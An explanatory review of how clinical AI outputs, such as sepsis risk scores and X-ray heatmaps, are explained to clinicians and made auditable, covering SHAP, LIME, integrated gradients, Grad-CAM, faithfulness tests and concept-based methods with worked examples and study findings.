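# Explaining AI outputs to clinicians and building medical AI that can be audited

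## What clinicians and auditors need to know about an AI output

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician predictions, warnings or recommendations about a particular patient. The first such systems, in the late 1950s, followed explicit rules. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (Gambetti, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes the present design, in which a machine-learning model fitted to past cases processes the patient's electronic health record, and a screen shows the clinician the resulting alert or recommendation, sometimes with an explanation. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, found that 71% of US acute care hospitals answering a national survey used predictive AI within their record systems in 2024, most often to predict inpatients' risks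 or the course of their health. Of the hospitals that used it, 80% got at least some of it from their record system's supplier.

Clinicians often cannot see the basis for an AI output. Rudin (2018) gives two possible reasons in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. The model may be too complicated for any human to understand, or its owner may keep it secret. Both apply to the Epic Sepsis Model, a widely used American product that predicts sepsis, a condition in which the body's response to an infection damages its own organs. Version 1, from 2018, was a logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of inputs. Anyone with the weights could have followed it, but the model was proprietary. Version 2, from 2022, adds up the results of many small decision trees, each fitted to correct the errors of the trees before it, and would be hard to follow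 even with full access.

### One patient and one number

A hypothetical patient on a general hospital ward has a fast heartbeat. Her blood lactate is also high, which can mean her tissues are short of oxygen. A sepsis model puts her risk at 40%. The average for patients on whom the hospital runs the model is 10%, and the hospital has set the alert threshold at 20%, so an alert appears.

If the model is well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, about 40 of every 100 patients with a 40% score will develop sepsis and 60 will not. Among patients who score exactly 20%, one in five will develop sepsis, so by setting the threshold there, the hospital has in effect decided that catching one case justifies four false alarms.

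Real alerts are wrong more often than that. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed version 2 of the Epic model through 227,091 hospital encounters in four US health systems. The model produced a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes. At the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, depending on the site. The share of correct alerts also depends on how researchers count them. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, another validation of the same model, 14.5% of alerts at a threshold of 25 were correct when each hospital stay was counted once. When every score was counted separately, the figure fell to about 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each true one.

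### What the clinician asks

The doctor at the bedside wants to know why the score is 40%, because the reason affects what she should do next. If lactate and heart rate raised it, she has reason to examine the patient for infection, but if it rose because a colleague ordered antibiotics an hour ago, it only reflects that colleague's suspicion. Version 1 of the Epic model took antibiotics as an input, which Wong and colleagues list among the likely causes of its poor performance.

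A clinician also needs to know how sure the model is and whether it suits this patient. Such information is context, meaning whatever else a person needs to judge an output, such as its uncertainty, its sources and the patients in the training and test data. Clinicians need to know, for example, that Epic advises against using version 2 scores from the first hour of care when no complete blood count is available. The University of Michigan validation excluded 30% of sepsis encounters for this reason.

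Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands in late 2024 about what a clinician should know before using such a system. Near the end of each interview, participants read descriptions of a single model in three formats. Two of these, the Model Card and Model Facts, were model labels, which are short standard documents on a model's purpose, data, results and limits. Developers write Model Cards largely for each other, while Model Facts borrows from drug labels and is written for clinicians. The third format was a completed TRIPOD-AI checklist, a standard for reporting prediction models in journals.

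Most participants wanted above all to compare the current patient with the patients whose data the model was built on. They asked where the data came from, how many people it covered and whom the developers had left out. One clinician gave the hypothetical example of a model that does not apply in pregnancy or above a body mass index of 30, and said that people forget such limits in daily practice. The clinicians found the area under the curve less useful. This figure measures how well a model ranks patients who have the condition above those who do not. One clinician said that a model scoring 0.88 can still strike the wrong balance between missed cases and false alarms for the question being asked. The AI experts also wanted an uncertainty band, so that clinicians could recognise an unusual case.

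Participants disagreed about warnings. AI experts suggested locking the software so that it gives no prediction for patients outside the model's scope. Some clinicians replied that they should judge whether a patient was within scope, and others expected colleagues to ignore yet another pop-up. No single format satisfied the participants. They liked the first page of Model Facts best and the Model Card least, but they wanted Model Facts to include the population size and exclusion criteria, which the TRIPOD-AI version supplied.

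The sample is small, and the researchers recruited some participants through their own professional networks. All eight clinicians worked in academic or specialised centres. A review of earlier work, *Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI*, also found a different emphasis. In that review, 14 of 16 articles stressed explanations given after the output, while health professionals showed least interest in how developers had prepared the data. The difference may come partly from the method, because the Dutch participants raised the origin of the data unprompted but their concern became more concrete once they had read a document with a section on it.

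Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, interviewed seven doctors and seven nurses in Australian intensive care and found that they put accuracy first. Participants saw alerts about deteriorating patients, each with two explanations from different methods. In one case the two methods gave different main causes, but few participants minded as long as the alert was right. Nine asked for the patient's history and other illnesses, and six for the level of certainty and possible bias in the prediction. Every alert in the exercise was correct. Staff on a ward don't yet know whether an alert is correct, so conflicting explanations may deserve more attention there than the participants gave them.

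### What the hospital and the investigator ask

A hospital deciding whether to install or keep a model needs to know whether it works at that hospital. All four health systems in the Epic study had tuned version 2 on their own past patients, and the results still varied widely. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia needed a threshold of 37. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have caught fewer cases, perhaps far fewer.

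In the survey by Chang and colleagues, 82% of hospitals using predictive AI had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy, and 71% had evaluated all or most of them. Fewer had evaluated all or most of their models for bias (57%) or for performance after launch (58%). About half of the hospitals surveyed responded, and they reported on their own practices, so a "yes" could mean anything from a thorough local study to a brief look.

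Suppose the invented patient collapses at four in the morning and dies. An investigator who arrives weeks later wants to know the score at each time, the lactate value the model had received by then, the software version, the screen on which the alert appeared, and what the person at that screen did. Staff could not reliably recall all this, since the median patient at Michigan received 93 scores. At the sites in that study, version 2 triggered the alerts while version 1 kept calculating scores in the background, so one patient could have two different scores at the same moment, only one of which could alert the staff.

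In August 2026, England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB) began investigating ambient voice technology, software that listens to consultations and drafts the notes. According to HTN's *Investigation launches into use of ambient voice technology in hospitals* (2026), HSSIB found indications that routes for recognising and reporting AI incidents are not yet mature enough to rely on. A month later, its interim chief executive, Rosie Benneyworth, argued in HSSIB's *Our response to the National Commission's recommendations on safe adoption of AI* (2026) that patients and professionals need easy ways to raise concerns.

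### Explaining one output or the whole model

A local explanation describes why a system gave a particular output, for example, "High lactate and a fast heart rate raised this patient's risk from 10% to 40%." A global explanation describes how the system behaves in general, for example, "Across all patients, lactate moves the score more than any other input."

Regulators and clinicians want different explanations. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar and colleagues, 2025) reports on four workshops that the UK medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, organised for regulators, clinicians and data scientists. The group looked at three models that predict heart attacks, built on 10,000 synthetic patient records: a logistic regression, a random forest (many decision trees that vote) and a neural network.

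The regulators valued explanations of the whole model. They saw from rankings of the inputs that a history of angina had the most influence in the regression and the neural network, while age had the most in the random forest, and they took this as a reason to compare several models before choosing one. They had little interest in how a model reached its result for one patient, as long as clinicians could use the explanation safely. The clinicians wanted explanations of single cases, which they could compare with their own knowledge, and a short briefing on the clinical factors behind the model. They had little interest in its inner workings.

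They also found the single-case charts slow to read. A more serious limit is that a chart can make a wrong prediction look reasonable. In one of the two sample cases, the network wrongly predicted, with 97% confidence, that a patient was at high risk. The chart attributed the prediction to age over 75, a heart rhythm disorder, kidney disease and a past stroke, all sensible reasons for concern, so nothing in it revealed the error. In a separate pilot with eight other clinicians, the regulators saw signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice and overlook evidence against it.

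The 18 experts included all six of the paper's authors, so their views are those of one small British group. *Clinician-informed XAI evaluation checklist with metrics (CLIX-M)* divides the work of judging explanations similarly, with clinicians assessing whether an explanation fits clinical reasoning and regulators assessing documentation and compliance.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

A readable model needs no separate explanation, because a person can follow the actual rules or terms it uses to calculate its output. For a model that nobody can read, developers compute a post hoc explanation, usually by running a second procedure on the finished model. Rudin argues that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere, because one that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and the original would be unnecessary.

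Faithfulness is how well an explanation matches what the model actually computed, and plausibility is how convincing it looks to a clinician. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) points out that an explanation can have either quality without the other. If the model based the 40% on the antibiotic order but the screen lists lactate and heart rate, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg consider this possibly the worst case, because the reader acts on a false belief about the model. An explanation that lists the hour of the blood test is faithful if the model used it, even though it looks absurd.

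Asking clinicians whether an explanation seems right therefore measures only its plausibility. Better decisions don't prove that an explanation is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is correct and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users learn to trust answers with meaningful words highlighted, and their performance improves, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answer. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports a comparable problem in real language models, where only 19% of the symptoms the models cited for their answers to clinical questions had driven those answers.

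Medical researchers still use the distinction, for instance in *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), but they haven't agreed on how to test for faithfulness. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) contrasts two standards. One requires the model's internal computation to use whatever the explanation names, while the other requires only that removing those things lowers the model's score. Jacovi and Goldberg don't expect any method to be faithful everywhere, and they recommend measuring how faithful a method is for particular tasks and kinds of input.

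### Explained systems and auditable systems

An audit systematically checks a system against stated criteria, using evidence that another person can examine. A system is auditable if it keeps this evidence and makes it available. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that when AI agents carry out long chains of actions, authorised people must be able to reconstruct and verify decisions afterwards. This requirement also suits hospitals. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, separate auditability from explainability. On their account, an outsider may be able to evaluate a system against a standard even if no one can explain its outputs.

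Suppose the ward's software shows a bar chart under the 40%, with lactate on top and heart rate below it. It overwrites each score after 15 minutes, and the vendor updates the model without recording the date. The doctor had an explanation that night, but the investigator doesn't have the score or its inputs and can't rerun the version that produced it. Now suppose the software shows only the number, so the doctor doesn't know why it is high, but stores every input, score, model version and click with a time stamp. The investigator can then reconstruct what happened that night, and an auditor can count how often the predicted event followed a 40% score over a year.

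People who use or receive advice from AI seem to want to verify its reasoning and trace its decisions. In a Romanian survey, *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, 87.8% of respondents said they would not trust an AI recommendation if they could not verify its reasoning, and support for traceable decisions was also strong. These are stated attitudes, and people may behave differently when they are busy.

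Explanations do help auditors, as Verma and colleagues acknowledge. The dispute over COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending, shows what goes wrong without reliable ones. Verma and colleagues cite an examination of COMPAS by the news organisation ProPublica as an audit that revealed racial bias. Rudin objects that ProPublica fitted its own simple model to the scores, found that race helped to predict them, and inferred that COMPAS used race. Rudin argues that the score may depend on race only through race's links with age and criminal history. Similarly, a hospital with a full log of sepsis scores could find that the model misses more cases in one group of patients, but would still have to find out why.

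## Measuring which patient data moved a prediction

The usual way to look for the reason behind a score is feature attribution, which gives each input a number for how much it moved the output. Clinicians on a ward often see these numbers as a bar chart, or as a heatmap if the input is a scan. Gambetti and colleagues found that more than 80% of the 31 studies they surveyed used post hoc methods such as SHAP and Grad-CAM, which are both feature attribution methods.

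### Sharing 30 points between two findings

The invented patient's risk of 40% is 30 points above the average. To divide those points between her high lactate and her fast heart rate, a program hides one or both findings from the sepsis model, fills the gaps with values from other patients, and averages the model's outputs. The average is 10% with both findings hidden, 22% with only her heart rate hidden, and 16% with only her lactate hidden. With neither hidden, the model's output is 40%.

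Lactate adds 12 points if the program reveals it first (from 10% to 22%) and 24 if it reveals it second (from 16% to 40%). Heart rate adds 6 points if revealed first and 18 if revealed second. The order matters because the two findings together raise the risk by 12 points more than the sum of their separate effects, and there is no obvious reason to credit those extra points to either one. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a group's winnings among its members, averages each finding's contribution over all possible orders. Lactate gets 18 points and heart rate 12, which add up to the full 30-point rise from 10% to 40%.

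For any number of inputs, the formula is:

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

Here φᵢ is the credit for input i, and n is the number of inputs. The sum runs over every set S of the other inputs, including the empty set. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the average output when the model has only those inputs. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly those inputs come before i, and the second is the change in average output when i is added to them. With two inputs this fraction is always one half, so lactate gets ½ × 12 + ½ × 24 = 18.

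Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of credits, one for each input, only this one meets three conditions. First, the credits plus the model's average output must equal its prediction. Second, an absent input must get no credit. Third, if the model changes so that an input adds at least as much as before in every combination of inputs, its credit must not fall.

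The number of combinations doubles with each input and passes a million at 20 inputs, so programs usually estimate the credits from a sample of them. Some kinds of model allow a shortcut. For example, if the model is a weighted sum of unrelated inputs, an input's credit is its weight times the difference between the patient's value and the average value.

Clinicians often see the result as a waterfall chart. For this patient, the chart would start at 10%, rise by a red bar of 18 points for lactate and another of 12 for heart rate, and end at 40%. Any finding that lowered her risk would have a blue bar. Real lists of contributions can be harder to read. *Temporal Sepsis Modeling* (2026) gives Shapley values for patients with a very high predicted risk. For one of them, the largest contributor was the lowest exhaled carbon dioxide reading taken while calcium was above 8.075, which had a Shapley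 value of 3.2. A probability cannot change by more than 1, so this value must be on another scale, and a doctor who doesn't know which one can't tell how much risk the finding added.

### Fitting a simple model around one patient

A year before SHAP, *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) proposed a different procedure called LIME. The program makes altered copies of the patient's record by removing findings at random, then runs the model on each copy. It fits a weighted sum of a few findings to the model's outputs, and counts copies more heavily if they resemble the real record. The weights in that sum are the explanation. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts flu, and the doctor sees sneezing and headache marked as evidence for it and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it.

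Suppose LIME tries all four combinations of the sepsis patient's two findings and halves a copy's weight for each finding it removes. The best-fitting sum starts at 4.7% and adds 20 points for lactate and 14 for heart rate, giving 38.7%, slightly below the model's 40%. No simple sum can match all four of the model's outputs, because the two findings have an extra effect together. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights makes LIME's fit produce the Shapley values. Those weights force the sum to match the model's output exactly when the model has all the findings and when it has none.

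The fit can be much worse on real data. *Explainability in action* used four healthcare datasets to compare LIME's simple models with the models they were meant to explain. The predicted probabilities agreed fairly well, with scores of 0.79 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. But on the diabetic retinopathy data, the simple model's yes-or-no decision matched the real model's in only 54% of cases. SHAP scored a perfect 1 for probabilities on all four datasets, but according to the study, this follows from how the method works on decision trees. Credits that add up correctly can still be wrong. Swapping the patient's two bars, so that lactate had 12 points and heart rate 18, would leave the total at 40%.

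Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that if the model behaves in a complicated way even for very similar patients, no short sum may match it faithfully. They suggested measuring how well the sum fits the model and showing the user the result. A clinician who saw "agrees with the model in 54% of similar cases" under a LIME chart would probably, and rightly, ignore the chart.

### Turning a scan into a heatmap

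LIME also works on images. It divides a picture into patches of similar pixels, makes many copies with different patches greyed out, and runs the model on each copy. In 2016, one such explanation of a large image network took about ten minutes. Methods based on gradients are usually faster. A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input changed very slightly.

A gradient map shows how sensitive a network's score for a chosen condition is to small changes in each pixel of the scan. Pixels with large gradients appear as bright points, so the clinician sees a fine speckle over the scan. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) observed that such maps look nearly the same whichever answer they are meant to explain.

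Gradients also miss inputs whose effect has levelled off. Suppose a model's sepsis risk rises with lactate up to 4 and stays flat above that. For a patient with a lactate of 6, a small change makes no difference, so the gradient is zero even though lactate raised her score. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, dealt with this by measuring gradients all the way from a neutral starting point, called the baseline, to the real input. For a scan, the baseline is usually a black image, which the program brightens in steps until it becomes the scan. The method, integrated gradients, gives pixel i the credit

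(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ ] dα

where x is the scan, x′ is the baseline, F is the model's output and α runs from 0 (the baseline) to 1 (the scan). The integral averages the pixel's gradient over the steps, and the program multiplies this average by how far the pixel has moved from the baseline. The credits add up to the difference between the model's output for the scan and for the black image. The calculation takes 20 to 300 runs of the network, and the clinician again sees a pixel-by-pixel map.

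Grad-CAM gives a less detailed but clearer picture. The later layers of an image network hold a stack of small grids, each of which responds to some visual pattern. Grad-CAM takes the last stack and weights each grid by the average gradient of the condition's score over that grid. It then adds the weighted grids together, sets negative values to zero, and stretches the result over the scan, where the clinician sees a soft coloured patch. The resolution is low. In a chest X-ray study described below, the grid was 10 by 10 for an image of 320 by 320 pixels, so each cell covered 32 by 32 pixels and a small nodule could fit inside one.

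### Where attributions go wrong

Laboratory values tend to move together, which makes it hard to divide credit for a prediction between them. Suppose the sepsis model also receives a lactate reading from a bedside machine that always matches the laboratory's. If the program hides one reading and replaces it with a value from any other patient, it creates records with, for example, a laboratory lactate of 6 and a bedside lactate of 1. No real patient has such a record, so the model has never had to process one. Sundararajan and colleagues suspected that such unrealistic mixtures distort Shapley-based attributions.

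The program could instead fill the gap only from patients who match the known reading. Knowing either lactate reading alone then gives a predicted risk of 22%, and the Shapley formula assigns 8 points to each lactate reading and 14 to heart rate. Heart rate now ranks first, although the patient and her 40% risk are unchanged. The scores would be the same even if the model ignored the bedside reading, because that reading still indicates the value of the one the model uses. Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in terms of matching patients, but their faster approximations assume that the inputs are unrelated. A clinician can't tell from the bars which calculation produced them.

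Results also depend on the comparison group. If the hospital's SHAP program took its background records from intensive care, where the average risk might be 25%, it would have only 15 points to divide among the same patient's data. *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a guide for clinical researchers, warns that the average patient in the data may not resemble a typical clinical case. When integrated gradients uses a black baseline on an X-ray, pixels that are already black get zero credit, however the model used them, because they don't differ from the baseline. Air from a collapsed lung looks dark, so the map can leave out some of the most important evidence.

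Even with the same comparison group, a second run can give a different explanation. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) explained the same predictions using five random draws of 100 background records, and found that disagreement arising from the explanation step was greater on larger datasets. *Lightweight structure-aware explanations for rule-based models*, a study of side effects of breast radiotherapy, measures such variation by running both LIME and SHAP five times for each patient. SHAP seems to be the more stable method. *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability* (2026) found that SHAP's rankings varied less than LIME's on several datasets, including diabetes and heart disease. For images, the review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites a fall of up to 53% in the stability of explanations after researchers added 10% noise to the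 input.

Different methods can also disagree even when each is calculated correctly. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that returns the smaller of two inputs, here 1 and 3, with a baseline of zero for both. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to the input of 1, because only that input limits the result. The Shapley value gives each input half, because the output stays at zero until both have risen. The researchers call the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective.

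*Quantifying the imputation paradox and XAI inconsistency in multi-source diabetes prediction* compared SHAP, LIME and permutation importance, which shuffles one input across all patients and measures the loss of accuracy. The highest correlation between any two methods' rankings was 0.11, which is close to no agreement. Some disagreement is expected because permutation importance describes the model's accuracy over a whole population, while LIME describes one prediction. But papers often report just one method, so their readers would not know that another could have ranked the inputs very differently.

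All these methods describe the model, which may have learned an association that does not show how to treat the patient. A model that takes antibiotic orders as an input, as version 1 of the Epic product did, could show a long red bar for antibiotics. Stopping the drugs might lower the score but harm the patient. The length of a bar also does not predict how much the score would change if the input changed. Lactate accounts for 18 points on the patient's chart, but replacing her lactate values with typical ones, while her heart rate stayed fast, would lower her risk by 24 points, from 40% to 16%.

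*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) proposes giving doctors a card alongside each SHAP plot to show how far the prediction could rise or fall if an input such as age changed. In one of its examples, the range is so wide that doctors could learn nothing useful about the model's behaviour from the plot, which would help a hospital to know before showing the plot to anyone.

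### Testing whether an attribution matches the model

An explanation should at least change when the model does. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this by replacing a network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, so that there was no real connection between image and answer to learn. Gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially in both tests. Guided Backpropagation, a variant of the gradient map that discards negative signals, barely changed when the weights became random. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several layers had become random, although the signs of the map's values no longer matched the original.

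*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) replied that these results depend on the images and the task. Guided Backpropagation also passed on tasks designed for the study, in which each picture contained more than one object but only one determined the answer. The randomisation checks can still expose a map that is unrelated to the model, but they are weak grounds for preferring one method to another.

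Removal tests measure faithfulness more directly. If lactate and heart rate produced the patient's score, hiding them should lower it sharply, and hiding everything else should hardly matter. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) ran both tests on hospital records in *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models*. They combined three prediction tasks (death, length of stay and a diabetic emergency) with three kinds of model, and compared each explanation method with a list of inputs in random order. Integrated gradients and SHAP did better than the random list in all nine combinations, and integrated gradients did better than SHAP in seven. LIME did worse than the random list in three. For models with attention layers, which learn how much weight to give each part of the record, a method that combines those weights with gradients did best.

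LIME used only 200 altered copies per patient in this comparison, whereas Ribeiro and colleagues used 5,000 in one of their timings, so more copies might have improved its results. Fan and colleagues advise against both LIME and SHAP, partly because of the computing time. They estimate that SHAP would take 300 hours to explain 137,778 mortality predictions, or about eight seconds each. That is too slow for a quick study of a whole hospital population but would be acceptable for a single alert.

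LIME and SHAP did better on short texts. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026), which included clinical triage, LIME and two versions of SHAP identified influential words better than random choice or removing one word at a time. Keeping only the top-ranked words raised the predicted probability of an emergency, because the filler words had been lowering it. The test used 100 cases and a small language model.

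On scans, how faithful a heatmap appears depends on how the researcher removes parts of the image. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) compared heatmap methods on a breast MRI model by deleting the most highlighted patches first and tracking the model's confidence. Confidence should fall quickly if the heatmap shows what the model relied on. When they painted the patches black, the best method scored 0.346 and random deletion 0.355, where lower is better. When they blocked the patches inside the network instead, the best methods scored 0.336 and random deletion 0.512. Black patches don't resemble anything in a real scan, so they probably disrupt the model wherever they are. Grad-CAM did well under every procedure, but the ranking of the methods changed. The model was right in only 57% of cases, and it is unclear whether the ranking would hold for a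 more accurate model.

### Comparing heatmaps with the disease

Researchers can also check heatmaps against radiologists' markings of where a disease is. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, tested seven heatmap methods on ten findings. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others marked the same images to show how well humans agree. Grad-CAM was generally the best method, but its overlap with the reference outlines was on average 26.6% worse than that of the three radiologists. Its brightest point fell inside the outline 29.4% less often than the points they chose. Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and those with complex shapes, although it beat the radiologists on overlap for two findings.

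A map that misses the disease may still correctly show what the model used. In this study, the model ranked images almost perfectly for tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but Grad-CAM's brightest point hit the device only 36% of the time. Saporta and colleagues could not tell whether Grad-CAM failed to show what the model used or correctly showed that the model used something other than the device.

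Jaheen (2026), in *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?*, tried to tell these explanations apart for mammograms. Grad-CAM's brightest point fell on 44% of cancers in dense breasts and 58% in others. In most of the study's comparisons, differences between the cancers accounted for at least half of the gap. Calcifications, which are clusters of tiny calcium specks, were more common in dense breasts, and the maps located them less well than solid lumps. Replacing each cancer with surrounding tissue lowered the models' scores less in dense breasts, so the models relied less on the cancer there. Removal tests suggested that the maps were broadly faithful, since deleting the most highlighted pixels lowered the score more than deleting the least highlighted in at least 94% of images. For some women with dense breasts, then, a map that misses the tumour may accurately show that the model missed it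 too. The data came from digitised film and included only tumours that a radiologist had found, so the study can't show what happens with cancers that dense tissue hides completely.

*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that larger models did not consistently produce better explanations in tests that included X-rays of collapsed lungs.

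In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) examined whether an odd-looking heatmap could alert clinicians to a wrong answer. They trained two networks on X-rays from one American hospital and tested them there, at Stanford, and at two hospitals in Hanoi. Between 47% and 66% of the findings the networks flagged were false alarms. The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap was concentrated on the chest and checked whether this helped identify the false alarms.

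Adding the heatmap measure to the model's confidence improved error detection very little, by at most 0.011 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the Hanoi images, 57% of one network's flags were wrong. Keeping the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42%, while keeping the half with the most concentrated heatmaps reduced it only to 50%. At the training hospital, selecting flags by heatmap was slightly worse than keeping them all. A rule fitted at that hospital made error detection worse in Hanoi, because the link between concentrated heatmaps and correct answers was reversed in the Hanoi images.

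Chapagai and colleagues explain part of this mathematically. In one of their networks, the values in the full map behind Grad-CAM add up to the condition's score, apart from a constant. The map therefore presents the same evidence as the score and cannot serve as an independent check on it. A confident false alarm comes from strong evidence, usually somewhere in the chest, so its map looks much like that of a correct finding. Both networks had passed the 2018 randomisation test, so passing it guarantees little. The maps also depended on the method. For the same network, the concentration measured in LIME's maps correlated only weakly with that measured in Grad-CAM's and SHAP's.

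Clinicians tend to like these maps. In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies and linked attribution maps more often to better opinions of the AI than to better decisions. The chest X-ray study does not rule out a more favourable result, because no radiologist looked at its maps. Its measure counted any highlight within the chest as plausible, whereas a radiologist might notice one over the wrong lung.

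## Explaining with clinical concepts, similar cases and changed inputs

A heatmap shows which parts of a scan influenced a network's output, but not which findings there mattered. A bright patch over the lower lung could mean fluid, a tumour or a pacemaker wire. Clinicians would name the finding, compare the patient with others they have seen, or ask whether a different test result would change their minds. Some explanation methods are meant to follow this reasoning, but clinicians have tested them much less often than heatmaps. Of the 51 imaging studies that Ud Din and colleagues reviewed, 37 covered attribution methods, 11 example-based methods and six concept-based methods.

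### Looking for a concept inside a finished model

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced the concept activation vector, which represents a human idea such as "bone spur" as a direction inside a network. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, its activations. To find the direction, a researcher collects X-rays that show bone spurs (30 can be enough) and a set of random X-rays, records the activations of both groups at one layer, and fits a linear classifier to separate them. The concept activation vector is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the images with spurs.

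The next step measures how the score for a diagnosis changes when the activations move slightly in that direction:

S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the list of activations for image x, h is the rest of the network, which turns activations into a score, and v is the concept vector. If S is positive, more of the concept would raise the score. The researcher calculates S for every image with the diagnosis and reports the share of images for which it is positive. For severe arthritis, a result of 0.8 would mean that more of the "bone spur" concept would raise the score in 80% of those images. This is a global explanation, and it counts a tiny increase in the score the same as a large one.

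Any set of images, even a random one, produces a vector. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times with different random images, and keep a concept only if its results differ consistently from 0.5.

A network can also represent a finding without using it. The *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that drafts radiology reports. Linear classifiers detected 17 chest findings from the model's activations, with an average area under the curve of 0.873, but the developers acknowledge that this does not show that the model relies on those findings when it answers.

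In *ICON decomposition*, Rane, Simnacher and colleagues (2026) showed how misleading such methods can be. They trained a skin-cancer model on photographs without a microscope-lens artifact, so the model could not have learned to rely on the artifact. They then audited the model with photographs in which the artifact appeared more and more often alongside melanoma. A linear classifier assigned the artifact up to 12% of the total importance, and two methods based on concept vectors also gave it high scores. The likely reason is that when an artifact and a disease occur together, a vector fitted to one partly points towards the other.

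The same paper proposes ICON, a method that analyzes all the concepts and the diagnosis together and divides the variation in a layer's activations among them. ICON attributed less than 1% of the variation in the last two layers to the artifact. It also reports how much variation none of the concepts explains, which can alert an auditor that the list of concepts is incomplete. ICON is still imprecise. In simulated data with known answers, its error in the internal layers was 0.22 to 0.34, where 0 is perfect and 1 is complete disagreement, compared with 0.39 to 0.52 for the best alternative.

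Vectors for the same finding can differ between hospitals too. *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors* (2025) calculated vectors for atelectasis, a partial collapse of the lung, from two public X-ray collections. Averaged vectors had a similarity of about 0.97 out of 1 within the same collection, but only 0.41 between collections. Two auditors using different collections could therefore test the same model for atelectasis and reach different conclusions.

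### Predicting the findings first

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) describes a network that uses the concepts in its calculation. The first part estimates a list of named findings from the image, and the second predicts the diagnosis from that list alone. In the main medical example, the first part graded ten features of a knee X-ray, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space, and the second used those grades to predict the severity of arthritis on a scale from 0 to 3. The typical error was 0.42 grades, slightly lower than the 0.44 of an ordinary network. Developers need labelled findings to train such a model, although in this case a quarter of the data was enough to match the ordinary network.

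If a radiologist sees that a supposed bone spur is an artifact, she can correct that finding, and the software recalculates the severity. Koh and colleagues simulated this by replacing estimated findings with values that radiologists had recorded. Correcting two findings reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. But corrections slightly worsened the predictions of a model trained with very little weight on getting the findings right.

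In *Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models*, Narain, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tried correcting the findings their model used to make diagnoses from intensive care records. The model identifies acute respiratory distress syndrome (ARDS), a severe form of lung failure. Some findings come from measurements, and a language model extracts others, such as pneumonia, from the notes. In one patient without ARDS, the language model marked ARDS as present based on the notes and the system made the wrong diagnosis, but changing that one finding corrected it.

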